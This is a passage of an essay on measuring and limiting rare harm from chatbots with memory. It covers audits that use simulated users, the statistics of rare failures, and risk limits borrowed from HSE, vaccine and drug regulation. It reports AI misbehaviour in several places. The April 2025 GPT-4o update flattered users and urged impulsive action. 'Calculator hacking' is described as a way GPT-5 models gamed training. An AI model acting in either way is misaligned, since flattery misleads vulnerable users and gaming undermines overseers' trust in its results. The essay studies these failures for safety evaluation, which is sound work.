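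The trials also have to be independent, and simulated ones often aren't. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, ran 810 conversations between nine chatbots and simulated users with psychiatric vulnerabilities. They made 30 user profiles by combining five vulnerabilities, such as mania, with six aims, such as getting help with a risky plan, and ran each profile three times against each chatbot. Repeated runs tended to get similar scores, with a correlation of 0.75. When trials come in groups of *m* with correlation ρ, *n* of them give about as much information about the average as

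n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent trials. Here that is 810 / 2.5, or 324. A developer who ran the same 30 profiles 2,000 times each would have 60,000 conversations but would still know about only 30 kinds of user.

### From ten turns to a year

The conversations in that study lasted at most ten turns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users. It was told to provoke a safety failure and could stop once it succeeded. This is a good way to find failures, but the failure rate doesn't apply to ordinary users. The chatbots behaved significantly better when the simulated user had the same six aims but was psychologically healthy, so the vulnerabilities did affect how the chatbots behaved.

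Claude Sonnet 4.5 also rated the chatbots' replies turn by turn. Its ratings correlated with those of individual clinicians at 0.49, while the clinicians' ratings correlated with each other at 0.41. The automatic judge therefore agreed with clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other, but clinicians disagree a lot about what is concerning. When the researchers replaced the Anthropic models playing the user and the judge with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score for concerning behavior rose from 1.02 to 1.9 on a ten-point scale. That was still the lowest score of any chatbot, but the difference would matter to a developer who had to meet a fixed limit.

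Researchers who study memory have simulated much longer histories. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) has up to 1,991 sessions per user but only ten users. If it were a safety test and none of the ten relationships showed harm, the upper bound on the rate of harm would still be about 26%. *DyadMem* (2026) has 3,065 episodes of about 17 sessions each, and the same result there would lower the bound to about 1 in 1,000. Both papers test how well agents remember, but they show that long simulations are feasible on this scale. A test with 60,000 episodes would be about twenty times the size of *DyadMem*.

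An evaluator also has to decide what to vary. In their position paper *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue that acceptable replies are not enough to show that sustained use is safe. They suggest varying the order in which users disclose things, the pauses between sessions, the memory settings and the topic, then checking, for example, whether the assistant grows more certain about something still unresolved. For Owen, this could mean simulating the same spring several times. In one version he mentions his lost job before the restaurant, in another he mentions it after, and in a third he goes quiet for a month and comes back with doubts.

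However, as Li and colleagues point out, simulated distress or dependence doesn't establish those outcomes in people. The 60,000 clean simulations would bound how often the assistant behaves in ways that a judge considers harmful, but measuring how often people come to harm requires data on people.

### Testing where the risk is

If all the risk falls on a known 1% of users, the evaluator can test only those users. If 600 trials show no harm, the upper bound on the rate of harm within the group is 3/600, or 0.5%. Across all users, the bound is 1% × 0.5% = 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000. Reaching the same bound by sampling from all users would take 60,000 trials without harm, a hundred times as many.

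This bound is valid only if the group contains everyone at risk. If the evaluator selects the group by psychiatric diagnosis, and the other 99% of users each have a 0.2% chance of serious harm, all 600 trials could show no serious harm while the assistant harms about 1 user in 500, forty times the bound. More generally, if the group contains only a share *c* of the harmful relationships, the bound has to be divided by *c*. It becomes 1 in 10,000 if the group contains half of them and 1 in 2,000 if it contains a tenth.

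The 600 trials cannot measure *c*, so the evaluator also has to test some people outside the group. If 6,000 trials there show no harm, the other users can add at most about 1 in 2,000 to the overall rate. Lowering that limit to 1 in 20,000 would again take nearly 60,000 trials. The reduction in trials comes from what the evaluator already knows about who is at risk, and no statistical method can replace that knowledge.

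Making the group too large is a much less serious mistake. If it covers 5% of users and includes everyone at risk, 3,000 clean trials give the same bound. An evaluator who is unsure whether to include debtors or the recently bereaved should therefore include them.

Even a careful clinician could choose the wrong users for the test group. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that chatbot behavior was generally less concerning with simulated users who had obsessive-compulsive disorder than with the others, except when they sought dependence on the chatbot or help with a risky plan. In the 2024 experiment on training with user feedback, standard benchmarks missed targeted harm. A test group chosen by diagnosis would also have missed the model that harmed users who liked red.

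### What the judge needs to know

A judge who sees only the reply may miss harm that depends on the user's circumstances. For *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to questions about health and money that anyone might ask. People with professional experience in health care or financial advice wrote profiles of users with low, medium and high vulnerability. OpenAI's o3 model then rated the safety of each answer on a seven-point scale, once for a generic user and once for a user described in a profile.

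For highly vulnerable users, the rating of the same answers fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For users with low vulnerability, it stayed at about 5 for health and between 5 and 6 for money. An evaluation for the generic user would therefore have been slightly too harsh for some people and much too lenient for the most vulnerable.

The models that gave the advice hadn't known the users' circumstances either, so in a second experiment the researchers added one, three or five facts about the user to each question. One version used the facts that ordinary chatbot users said they would be most likely to mention, and the other used those that professionals considered most relevant to safety. The two lists were almost the same. With five facts, the rating for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to nearly 4, still about a point lower than when the judge had no profile.

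The size of these differences is uncertain, because o3 is a language model and the researchers didn't validate its ratings against human experts. It might mark down almost any advice once it has read that the user is ill and in debt. Some ratings for low-vulnerability users went up, so o3 evidently doesn't mark down advice whenever it sees a profile, but it could still be biased when the user is vulnerable. One check would be to mix in answers that experienced advisers had written for vulnerable clients. If o3 rated those as unsafe too, the problem would be its judging rather than the advice.

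Kempermann and colleagues did not test memory features. An assistant with memory may have far more than five facts about a user, which could help it give safer advice or make it more sycophantic. In either case, the judge should see the whole history, the memory store, and any facts about the user that the assistant never learned. Otherwise the judge will miss the same risks the assistant missed.

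### Hard cases are not a sample of users

Some published scores can be mistaken for failure rates. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August and October 2025 versions of ChatGPT's default model. The share of acceptable replies rose from 27.3% to 92.6% on a test about delusions, psychosis and mania, and from 50.7% to 97.6% on a test about emotional reliance.

OpenAI built the tests behind the August figure from cases that its existing models had handled badly, which raises the error rates, and it warns that these rates do not represent average traffic. The figure therefore doesn't mean that ChatGPT mishandled 73% of its conversations with people in psychosis.

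The size of the improvement doesn't carry over to ordinary use either. On the mental-health test, the failure rate fell by 90%, from 72.7% to 7.4%. But if only 1 in 1,000 sensitive conversations resembles the test cases, and both versions fail in 0.1% of the others, the overall failure rate falls from about 0.17% to 0.11%, a cut of 38%. OpenAI estimated that the update reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. A test made from old models' mistakes also tends to miss new mistakes that an update introduces.

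In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) later measured how well such hard cases predict what happens after release, and compared them with a simple alternative. For the alternative, they took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior and compared the results with real traffic after the release. In all, they analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models.

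When the rate of a misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation had predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. Tests on hard cases had predicted it 54% of the time, barely better than chance. These tests are still useful for finding out how badly a model can fail and whether a particular fault has been fixed.

The simulation's predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. That is impressive for rare behavior, but a predicted rate of 1 in 20,000 could turn out to be 1 in 4,000. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training process that had first appeared in GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the real figure was 35.2, mostly because the simulated software environment differed from the real one. On average, the method was no more accurate than assuming that each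 rate would stay the same as the previous model's, and it did better mainly where the rates changed.

For judging relationships, the main limitation is that the new model writes only one reply. The user's earlier messages were reactions to the old model, and the method doesn't show what the user would have said next. The researchers tried simulating several turns and found no meaningful improvement, but they were predicting misbehavior in single replies. They had also removed the identifiers that link conversations to accounts. A company could adapt the method by sampling accounts instead of conversations and giving the new model each user's memory store. It would then learn how the new model treats people at many points in their relationships, but not how those relationships would develop.

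### Extrapolating from small samples

A trial is more informative if it estimates the probability of a harmful reply instead of only recording whether one occurred. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, 313 harmful requests. When the model always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

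Sampling 10,000 replies to everything is expensive, so they used a technique called importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version, sampled *k* replies from that, and corrected for the difference between the two versions:

estimated rate = (1/k) × Σ h(x_i) × p(x_i) / q(x_i)

Here h(x_i) is 1 if reply x_i is harmful and 0 if not, p is the original model's probability of writing that reply, and q is the unsafe version's. For example, the unsafe version might give a harmful reply a tenth of the time, and the original might be a thousand times less likely to write each of those replies. Then 500 samples from the unsafe version contain about 50 harmful replies, each of which counts as 0.001, and the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. If the 500 samples came from the original model instead, they would usually contain no harmful replies.

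The method also worked for sycophancy in a test with two small models and 20 leading questions. An assistant's prompt includes the user's notes, so a developer could estimate the risk separately for each user. But the estimates depend heavily on wording. Rephrasing one question about spreading xenophobia raised a model's probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to about one in five. A developer would therefore have to try many phrasings with each user's notes. The method also requires the model's weights, which outside auditors of ChatGPT or Claude do not have. Angell and colleagues outline a version for longer conversations but have not tested it.

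In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the riskiest queries in a small test to predict how risky the worst queries will be in a much larger deployment. They found that the logarithm of the highest probability of a bad reply tends to shrink by about the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a 10^−6 chance of producing a bad reply and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 10^−4 chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, the riskiest of 10,000 queries will have a chance of about 10^−2.7, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 10^−1.8, or 1 in 60. The developer gets this warning even though the test probably produced no bad reply.

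They fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

These forecasts assume that later queries come from the same population as the test queries, which is risky when the units sampled are people. If 1 user in 10,000 is experiencing psychosis, a random sample of 1,000 users has a 90% chance of including none. The riskiest users in that sample would then reveal little about how the assistant treats someone with psychosis. Extrapolation therefore doesn't replace deliberate testing of vulnerable groups, though it could reduce the number of trials needed within each group.

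### Watching for harm after release

Since testing can rule out rare harm only at great expense, a company also has to monitor the assistant in use. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 relationships is harmful, and that a detector catches 90% of these but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. Among a million relationships, the result is:

| | Harmful | Not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| All relationships | 100 | 999,900 |
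| Flagged | 90 | about 1,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,090 flags, about 8%, are correct. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a flag leads to. The 1,000 people flagged by mistake lose little if the assistant just becomes more careful, but a great deal if their account is locked or a relative is alerted. If a human reviewer confirmed 90% of the true cases and 5% of the false ones, 81 of the 131 confirmed flags, or 62%, would be correct, provided the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. The reviewer would have to read many private conversations to do this.

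The number of flags is a poor guide to the number of harmful relationships. Here the detector flags 0.109% of relationships, and nearly all of those flags are false alarms. If the true false-alarm rate were 0.08% instead of 0.1%, the same number of flags would imply that about 1 in 3,100 relationships is harmful, not 1 in 10,000. A better estimate divides the number of cases that reviewers confirm by the share of harmful relationships the detector is thought to catch. That share is uncertain, because a company can measure it only on cases it already knows about.

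A company could use stored memories to test a new model for harm before releasing it. It could put a fixed set of questions to the model with each user's memory store in the prompt, asking each one several times to average out chance. It could then repeat the questions with the notes about job losses, illness or loneliness removed. If Owen's notes make the advice about his savings worse, the assistant fails the condition that notes revealing a vulnerability must not make harmful replies more likely. A random sample of stores is enough to estimate how common such failures are. Testing every store would also identify which users need protection, and the company could repeat the test whenever it changed the model or the memory software.

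The test threatens privacy because it would process intimate notes about people who never agreed to it, and a list of the memory stores that failed would identify people who are easy to manipulate. Li and colleagues warn that concern for long-term safety must not become an excuse for unlimited surveillance, and they recommend getting consent, limiting retention and collecting as little data as possible. A company could run the test automatically, keep only the result, and give affected users a more careful version of the assistant without any employee reading their notes. It could also test only volunteers' stores, but volunteers may be more or less vulnerable than other users.

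Picano and Niyato (2026), in *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI*, propose building the safeguard into the assistant itself. Their system tracks five stages of a relationship, from using the assistant as a tool to replacing human relationships with it. It cannot observe the stage directly, so it estimates it from cues in the user's messages. Before each reply, it considers different strategies, such as offering companionship or maintaining boundaries, and allows only those that can begin a plan satisfying

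P(no harmful stage within the next L turns) ≥ 1 − δ

under every model of the user it considers plausible. This resembles a tail standard for each person, with δ as the tolerated risk.

The guarantee holds only if one of those models describes the user well enough, and so far Picano and Niyato have tested the planning only in simulation. A limit on the risk over the next few turns also allows much more risk over a year. If δ were 1% and a relationship lasted 50 such periods, the chance of reaching a harmful stage could be as high as 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. So an evaluator would still have to check how whole relationships turn out.

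### Compared with what

Measuring how much harm memory adds requires randomly giving memory to some accounts and not to others; finding harmful conduct is not enough. Comparing users who chose memory with those who didn't is a poor substitute for random assignment. Li and colleagues describe a four-week chatbot trial in which the assigned conditions made no significant difference to the outcomes, but people who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse, perhaps because they were already struggling.

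A randomized comparison needs very large groups when the harm is rare. Suppose 4,000 in every million users suffer a catastrophe each year when the assistant has no memory, and 4,100 do when it has memory. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about 6.3 million accounts in each group.

A test could instead count only the harm that reviewers attribute to the assistant's conduct. If memory raises the rate of such harm from 1 to 2 in 10,000 accounts, about 235,000 accounts in each group are enough to detect the increase. The reviewers shouldn't know which accounts had memory. This count leaves out any catastrophes that memory helped to prevent.

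Stratified testing helps here too. If the extra 100 catastrophes all fall on a known 1% of users, whose risk rises from 4% to 5%, testing about 6,700 of them in each group is enough to detect the increase. Giving vulnerable people a feature that the company suspects will harm them would be hard to justify. The test is easier to justify if the company runs it when nobody yet knows whether the feature helps or harms, gives it to half of the eligible users first, and stops early if things go badly.

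Common effects are easier to detect. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which three weeks of repeated conversations with a sycophantic AI affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real-world social interactions. A company could also randomize individual memories, as *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) proposes, by sometimes leaving a relevant note out of the prompt and comparing the results. This requires far fewer people because each user can serve as their own comparison. But it measures how a note changes particular replies, not how a year of such replies affects the user.

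### An update that users liked

A company can run several kinds of test and still release a harmful change, as OpenAI did with its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI describes the release in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, it was clear that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts, fueling their anger and urging them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day.

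The update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of memory and user feedback. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, the automated tests generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of others, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions.

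A larger A/B test wouldn't have helped. The test measured ratings, preferences and usage, which can all improve when a model flatters people, so adding users would only have made the company more confident in the wrong answer. In its first post about the episode, which a user copied to the company's forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

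In its later account, OpenAI said that memory made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence that memory broadly increased sycophancy. That would be true if memory hardly mattered, and also if it seriously harmed a small share of users and did not affect the rest. The account gives no figures to distinguish these possibilities, so it cannot show that memory caused the problem or that memory is safe.

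The episode is also weaker evidence of the need to test for rare harm than it may seem. OpenAI noticed the flattery within days, and a few hundred simulated conversations scored for sycophancy would probably have revealed it. It has since said it will add such tests and block releases over behavior problems even when A/B results look good. These changes should catch another update that flatters nearly everyone. But if an update flattered only 1 user in 10,000, a group of 30 testers would have about a 0.3% chance of including an affected user, and average scores would hardly move.

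## How many harmful relationships to tolerate

Under a capped mean, an evaluator can reject a popular assistant for harming too many people, but someone first has to decide how many is too many. A limit of one in a thousand makes the calculations easy, but there is no other reason to choose it. Regulators of factories, vaccines and drugs have had to set real limits, and their reasons for choosing those limits are more applicable to chatbots than the numbers themselves.

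### Building a limit

An evaluator has to decide which harms to count together. Two users might each lose $5,000 by following the same bad advice. One earns it back by autumn, while the other is evicted and takes years to recover. If the evaluator grades harms by severity and by how far people recover, these two cases fall into different grades, each with its own limit. If one limit covered all "serious harm", a company could stay within it while the cases shifted from lost savings to deaths.

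The limits in this table are invented to show the method. The last column converts each limit into a number of people, for an assistant with 1.2 billion weekly users.

| Grade of harm | Example | Yearly limit | People harmed at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious, with recovery within a year | Losing a month's pay | 1 in 1,000 | 1.2 million |
| Serious, with recovery over several years | Losing most of one's savings | 1 in 10,000 | 120,000 |
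| Permanent | Lasting disability | 1 in 100,000 | 12,000 |
| Fatal | Suicide | 1 in a million | 1,200 |

The real numbers would be higher, because more people use an assistant over a year than in any one week. Anyone choosing a limit should look at both the rate and the number of deaths, because one in a million sounds negligible even when it amounts to 1,200 deaths.

The period matters as much as the rate. A yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 becomes about 1 in 100 over ten years. A weekly risk of 1 in 1,000 becomes about 1 in 20 over a single year, if it falls on people at random.

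Finally, the limit should apply to excess harm, so the evaluator has to subtract the harm that would have happened anyway. Suppose that without the assistant, 10 in every 100,000 of its users would die by suicide in a given year, roughly the world rate. That is 120,000 people. A limit of 1 in a million allows 1,200 more deaths, an increase of 1%. Nobody could detect that increase by watching the total, which might easily move by 1% for other reasons. The company would need a randomized comparison or a careful review of individual cases. Ruling out a rate of 1 in a million by testing would take about three million trials with no harm.

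### Britain's limits on the risk of death

In 2001, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which uses numerical thresholds to sort hazards into three regions by the yearly risk of death they impose on an individual.

| Region | Workers | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 |
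| Tolerable if kept as low as reasonably practicable | Between the two | Between the two |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million |

The figures are guidelines, and HSE allows exceptions, for example when emergency crews are saving lives. On its current website, HSE says that the framework has not changed and that HSE still relies on it. HSE (2025) is reviewing its guidance to inspectors on what is reasonably practicable, but doesn't intend to change the principles.

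The framework works much like a capped mean. In the top region, HSE applies what it calls an equity-based criterion, under which everyone has a right to a certain level of protection whatever the benefits to others. Lower down, it mainly weighs costs against benefits, but a company below the cap must still reduce the risk wherever it reasonably can. A capped mean alone doesn't include this duty, so a developer that was allowed 12,000 harmful relationships and had 9,000 could stop working on the problem.

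HSE's upper limits are far too high to use as targets for a chatbot. A risk of 1 in 10,000 among 1.2 billion people would mean 120,000 deaths a year. HSE says these limits rarely constrain activities in practice, because it derived them from the activities that are hardest to control. Even in construction, the death rate in 1999/2000 was about 1 in 21,000, far below the limit for workers.

HSE's limits also concern the risk to an exposed individual, which an average over all users can hide. If an assistant's average risk of death is 1 in a million and all of it falls on a vulnerable 1% of users, each of them faces a risk of 1 in 10,000. That risk is at the edge of HSE's unacceptable region, even though the average is at the edge of the broadly acceptable one.

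In Britain in the late 1990s, the average yearly risk of dying from a domestic gas fire, explosion or carbon monoxide poisoning was about 1 in 1.5 million. But some landlords skipped cheap safety checks, which put their tenants, many of them young, at greater risk. The Health and Safety Executive responded with firm enforcement and publicity, even though the average risk was already below the level that people often regard as broadly acceptable. Limits on harmful relationships with an assistant should likewise apply to each group the company can recognize as vulnerable, as well as to all users together.

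HSE's limit for workers is ten times looser than its limit for the public. It describes the public as having a risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society", whereas workers are paid for the job and can learn its dangers. Chatbot users fall in between. They choose the product and benefit from it, but memory is often on by default and nobody tells them how large the risk is. A former partner whom a user tracks down with the assistant's help did not choose the product and does not benefit from it. For harm to such people, the limit should be at least as strict as HSE's limit for the public.

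### A vaccine withdrawn and a drug brought back

Medical regulators have judged products that help most people and seriously harm a few. Two American decisions seem inconsistent at first, because only the product with the lower rate of harm left the market.

RotaShield, licensed in August 1998, protected infants against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhea. According to *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the vaccine also caused intussusception, in which the bowel folds in on itself and becomes blocked. Without the vaccine, between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 3,000 infants develop intussusception in their first year. RotaShield added one or two cases per 10,000 vaccinated infants, an increase of 20% to 60%. Nearly all infants with the condition recover fully if doctors treat them promptly.

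Trials before licensing had given only a faint hint of the problem. Across 27 trials of several rotavirus vaccines, there were five cases among 10,054 vaccinated infants and one among 4,633 who received a placebo, which was not a statistically significant difference. After the launch, doctors' reports of 15 cases led CDC to recommend pausing vaccination in July 1999 while it investigated. In October, its advisory committee withdrew the recommendation to vaccinate, and the manufacturer withdrew the product.

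Withdrawing the vaccine meant giving up large benefits. CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation* reports that rotavirus caused 20 to 40 deaths and more than 50,000 hospitalizations a year in the United States. In trials, the vaccine had prevented almost all hospitalizations from the virus. Vaccinating all of the about four million infants born each year would have caused 400 to 800 extra bowel obstructions and prevented tens of thousands of hospital stays.

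CDC gives two reasons for the decision. Intussusception is serious, and people believed that oral rehydration could prevent most of the severe complications of rotavirus in the United States. The second reason is open to challenge, because 50,000 children a year were being hospitalized for rotavirus even though rehydration treatment was available. But it explains why the committee did not simply subtract the harms from the benefits. The committee thought parents could get much of the benefit without the risk. It also warned that its decision might not apply in countries where rotavirus did far more damage.

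Natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, treats multiple sclerosis (MS) and Crohn's disease. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in November 2004. It came off the market three months later, after three patients in clinical trials developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that usually kills or severely disables. Psychiatric Times' *FDA advisory panel recommends approval Tysabri* reported that all 12 members of an advisory panel voted in March 2006 to approve it for MS, although five opposed recommending it as a first treatment. The drug returned to the market that June.

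The current label, FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, estimates the risk of PML for different groups of patients. The risk is 1 in 10,000 for patients without antibodies to the virus that causes it. For patients who have antibodies and have previously taken immunosuppressants, it reaches 7 in 1,000 in the fifth and sixth years on the drug. That is at least 35 times the extra risk from RotaShield, and PML is a much worse harm.

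The FDA could accept this rate because of who took the drug and the conditions they took it under. Its *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)* says the drug was meant for MS patients who had not responded well enough to other treatments or could not tolerate them. The same patient ran the risk and received the benefit. Each patient had to discuss the risk with a doctor, enroll in a monitoring program, have a brain scan before starting, and return for regular evaluations.

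Jones and Katz of the FDA describe how the program enforced these conditions in *Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) in Natalizumab-Treated Patients*. Staff at the infusion site complete a checklist before every dose. If any answer is positive, they withhold the infusion until the prescriber gives specific permission. If the site does not return the checklist, the company generally sends no more of the drug for that patient.

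The FDA also learned from the monitoring who was at risk. In 2006, it told patients that no one could predict who would get PML. Because the program followed everyone, the agency could later see that the risk rose with longer treatment and was higher in patients who had previously taken immunosuppressants. It had at first suspected that combining natalizumab with other drugs caused the problem, but in 2008 it described two new cases, the first since the drug's return, in patients who had not recently taken any such drug.

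Whether the program saves lives is less certain. Jones and Katz end their presentation by asking, "Does it really help?" No known treatment works reliably against PML. Patients diagnosed before they had symptoms have done better, but according to the label, this could be because their disease was different rather than because it was found early.

### Which product a chatbot resembles

For most users, memory is closer to the RotaShield vaccine, because they have no illness that memory treats and can get much of the benefit from the same assistant with memory switched off. The convenience of not having to repeat details such as a nut allergy can hardly justify a rare but grave harm.

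Natalizumab is a better comparison for a user with few alternatives, like the person who relied heavily on ChatGPT because doctors were hard to reach and money was short. A higher risk could be worth taking for that person. But the FDA accepted natalizumab's risk only if patients had it explained to them, were screened and were checked regularly, and a user who leaves a default setting on gets very little of this. Anthropic's practice of keeping health out of Claude's memory unless the user opts in is a small step towards informed consent.

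A developer could adopt more of the program. Before using notes about someone's health or debts, it could explain to the user in plain language what might go wrong. Every six months, it could ask whether the user still wants these notes kept. As an equivalent of the pre-infusion checklist, the software could check whether Owen's notes mention a lost job when he asks about moving his savings and, if they do, send the question to a more careful version of the assistant.

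The drug's figures also show why a single rate for everybody would be a poor rule. Natalizumab's risk in the highest group is about 70 times the risk in the lowest, and for most groups the risk grew over several years of treatment. If memory also becomes more dangerous as notes accumulate, a company gaining many new users will have a misleadingly low average rate of harm, because most of its relationships are new. Its limit should apply separately to first-year, second-year and older relationships.

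### Whether a larger company should face a stricter limit

If the rate of harm stays the same while the number of users grows tenfold, ten times as many people are harmed. HSE notes that a hazard may pose a low risk to any one person while the total risk across the population is still unacceptable to society.

A limit on the number of victims would have odd effects, though. If a company with 1.2 billion users split into twelve companies with 100 million each, every new company could meet a limit that the original had broken, without anyone being safer. A safe assistant could also break the limit by winning users from a more dangerous rival, even though the switch would reduce total harm. Each user's risk doesn't depend on how many other people use the product, so the tolerated rate should be the same for products of any size.

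The effort to get below that rate should grow with the number of users. Suppose a safeguard costs £10 million a year and prevents one death a year for every ten million users. A company with a million users would spend £100 million for each death prevented, while one with 1.2 billion users would prevent 120 deaths a year at about £83,000 each. In 2001, HSE's benchmark for the value of preventing a death was about £1 million, and higher for risks that people particularly dread. Using that figure, a regulator could excuse the small company from installing the safeguard but not the large one, even if both were already well below the cap.

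The number of people harmed by a single cause also matters. For a major industrial site, HSE regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. At exactly 50 deaths, that threshold averages one death per century, so a low average is not enough to make the risk tolerable. HSE says the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations, and a harmful chatbot update affects people one at a time and in different places.

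The comparison is still useful. OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update to everyone in two days, and a larger company can harm more people with the same mistake. A developer could set a limit on the chance that any one release seriously harms more than a stated number of users. It could meet this limit by giving each update to 1% of users first, provided it waits long enough for slow harms to appear. That may take months, since RotaShield was available for nine months before the pause.

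### Whether lives saved can pay for lives lost

An assistant that talks 3,000 people out of suicide and contributes to 1,000 suicides has saved lives overall. Its developer might argue that only the balance should count. HSE makes a similar point about electricity, which kills about one person in a million each year but saves many more by providing light and heat and running life-support machines.

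With electricity, though, nearly everyone gets the protection and runs the risk, as does each natalizumab patient. An assistant with memory might instead rescue users who question its advice and endanger those who trust it completely. The trusting users could fairly object that the company is sacrificing their lives to rescue other people.

Benefits should also count against a harm only if they depend on whatever causes it. The committee that rejected RotaShield gave less weight to the illness the vaccine prevented because it believed rehydration could prevent the worst of that illness. Similarly, if an assistant saves people by recognizing a crisis in the current conversation, that does not justify a memory feature that leads it to flatter other users.

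People who care mainly about totals can reply that withdrawing the assistant would lead to 2,000 more deaths. That is a good argument against withdrawing the product while its developer works on the problem, but the developer still has to do that work. If it can prevent half of the 1,000 suicides and keep all 3,000 rescues, the rescues are no reason to leave those 500 people unprotected.

### Zero, and failures the company already knows about

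A limit of zero suicides, which many people would say is the only acceptable number, would rule out any assistant used on this scale. No finite test could show that a company had met that limit.

A standard of zero makes more sense as a rule about conduct than as a promise about outcomes. British regulations banned raw lead glazes once safer ones were available, without promising that no potter would ever suffer lead poisoning, and poisoning in the industry became rare. A developer can likewise adopt a rule that its assistant must never encourage suicide, while knowing that the assistant will sometimes break it.

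Under a rule, the company must treat every violation as a fault to investigate and correct, however few there are. This distinguishes a rule from a tolerated rate, though a critic might equate the two because the company releases the product expecting some violations. With an allowance of 1,200 cases, the company would not have to act on the 400th.

This also answers most of the question about failures that a company knows about and can fix. HSE expects employers to start from established good practice, whatever the estimated risk. If good practice requires a guard on a machine, the employer must fit one however briefly anyone uses the machine, and cannot justify leaving it off because accidents without it are only 1 in 100,000. Similarly, a developer that knows its software saves a user's plan but drops the assistant's warning about it should not defend the omission by citing a low rate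 of harm if it has a remedy that works.

Whether a company "can fix" a harm depends partly on what else the fix would remove. The strictest filter that Pulipaka and colleagues tried on stored notes removed most of the flattery and nearly all the benefit of memory. In its constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave, Anthropic argues that unhelpfulness is never trivially safe and that excessive caution carries risks as real as those of harm. A company may therefore reject a remedy whose drawbacks are grossly out of proportion to the harm it prevents. It should have to show that this is true of the particular remedy, because "excessive caution" could otherwise excuse almost any known fault.

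Repairs also take time, and a company may have to tolerate a known failure until a fix is ready. Meanwhile, it can switch memory off for the affected users or topics. Similarly, CDC recommended the pause in RotaShield vaccinations three months before its advisers reached a decision.

### A limit for memory itself

Comparing an assistant only with having no assistant can hide the harm a memory feature does. In an invented example, 4,000 in every million people would suffer a catastrophe in a given year without an assistant.

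| | Catastrophes prevented | Catastrophes caused | Total remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0 | 0 | 4,000 |
| Assistant without memory | 2,800 | 300 | 1,500 |
| Assistant with memory | 3,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Memory prevents 200 catastrophes per million people but causes 700, so the assistant leaves 500 more people per million badly off than it would without memory. An evaluator who asks only whether the whole product does more good than harm would miss this, because the assistant with memory still halves the number of catastrophes compared with having no assistant.

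A separate limit for memory makes sense because users can switch memory off and keep using the assistant. Developers might object that memory isn't a separate product, since users expect it and other features depend on it, and that nobody sets a separate limit for a car's steering wheel. But a car can't be driven without a steering wheel, while users who switch off memory always have a close alternative that provides much of the benefit, as the committee believed there was for RotaShield.

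A limit on the harm that memory adds could also reward a company for neglecting the version without memory. If that version caused 900 catastrophes instead of 300, memory would seem to add only 100 rather than 700. The evaluator therefore also needs a limit on the total harm the assistant causes.

HSE's boundary of 1 in a million a year is a reasonable ceiling on the risk of death that memory adds, because people accept risks of that size in daily life without much thought. Among 1.2 billion users, it would still allow 1,200 extra deaths a year, which is a lot if memory offers only convenience. The company should be able to show serious benefits, such as remembering a dangerous drug allergy, and should keep reducing the risk even once it is below the ceiling.

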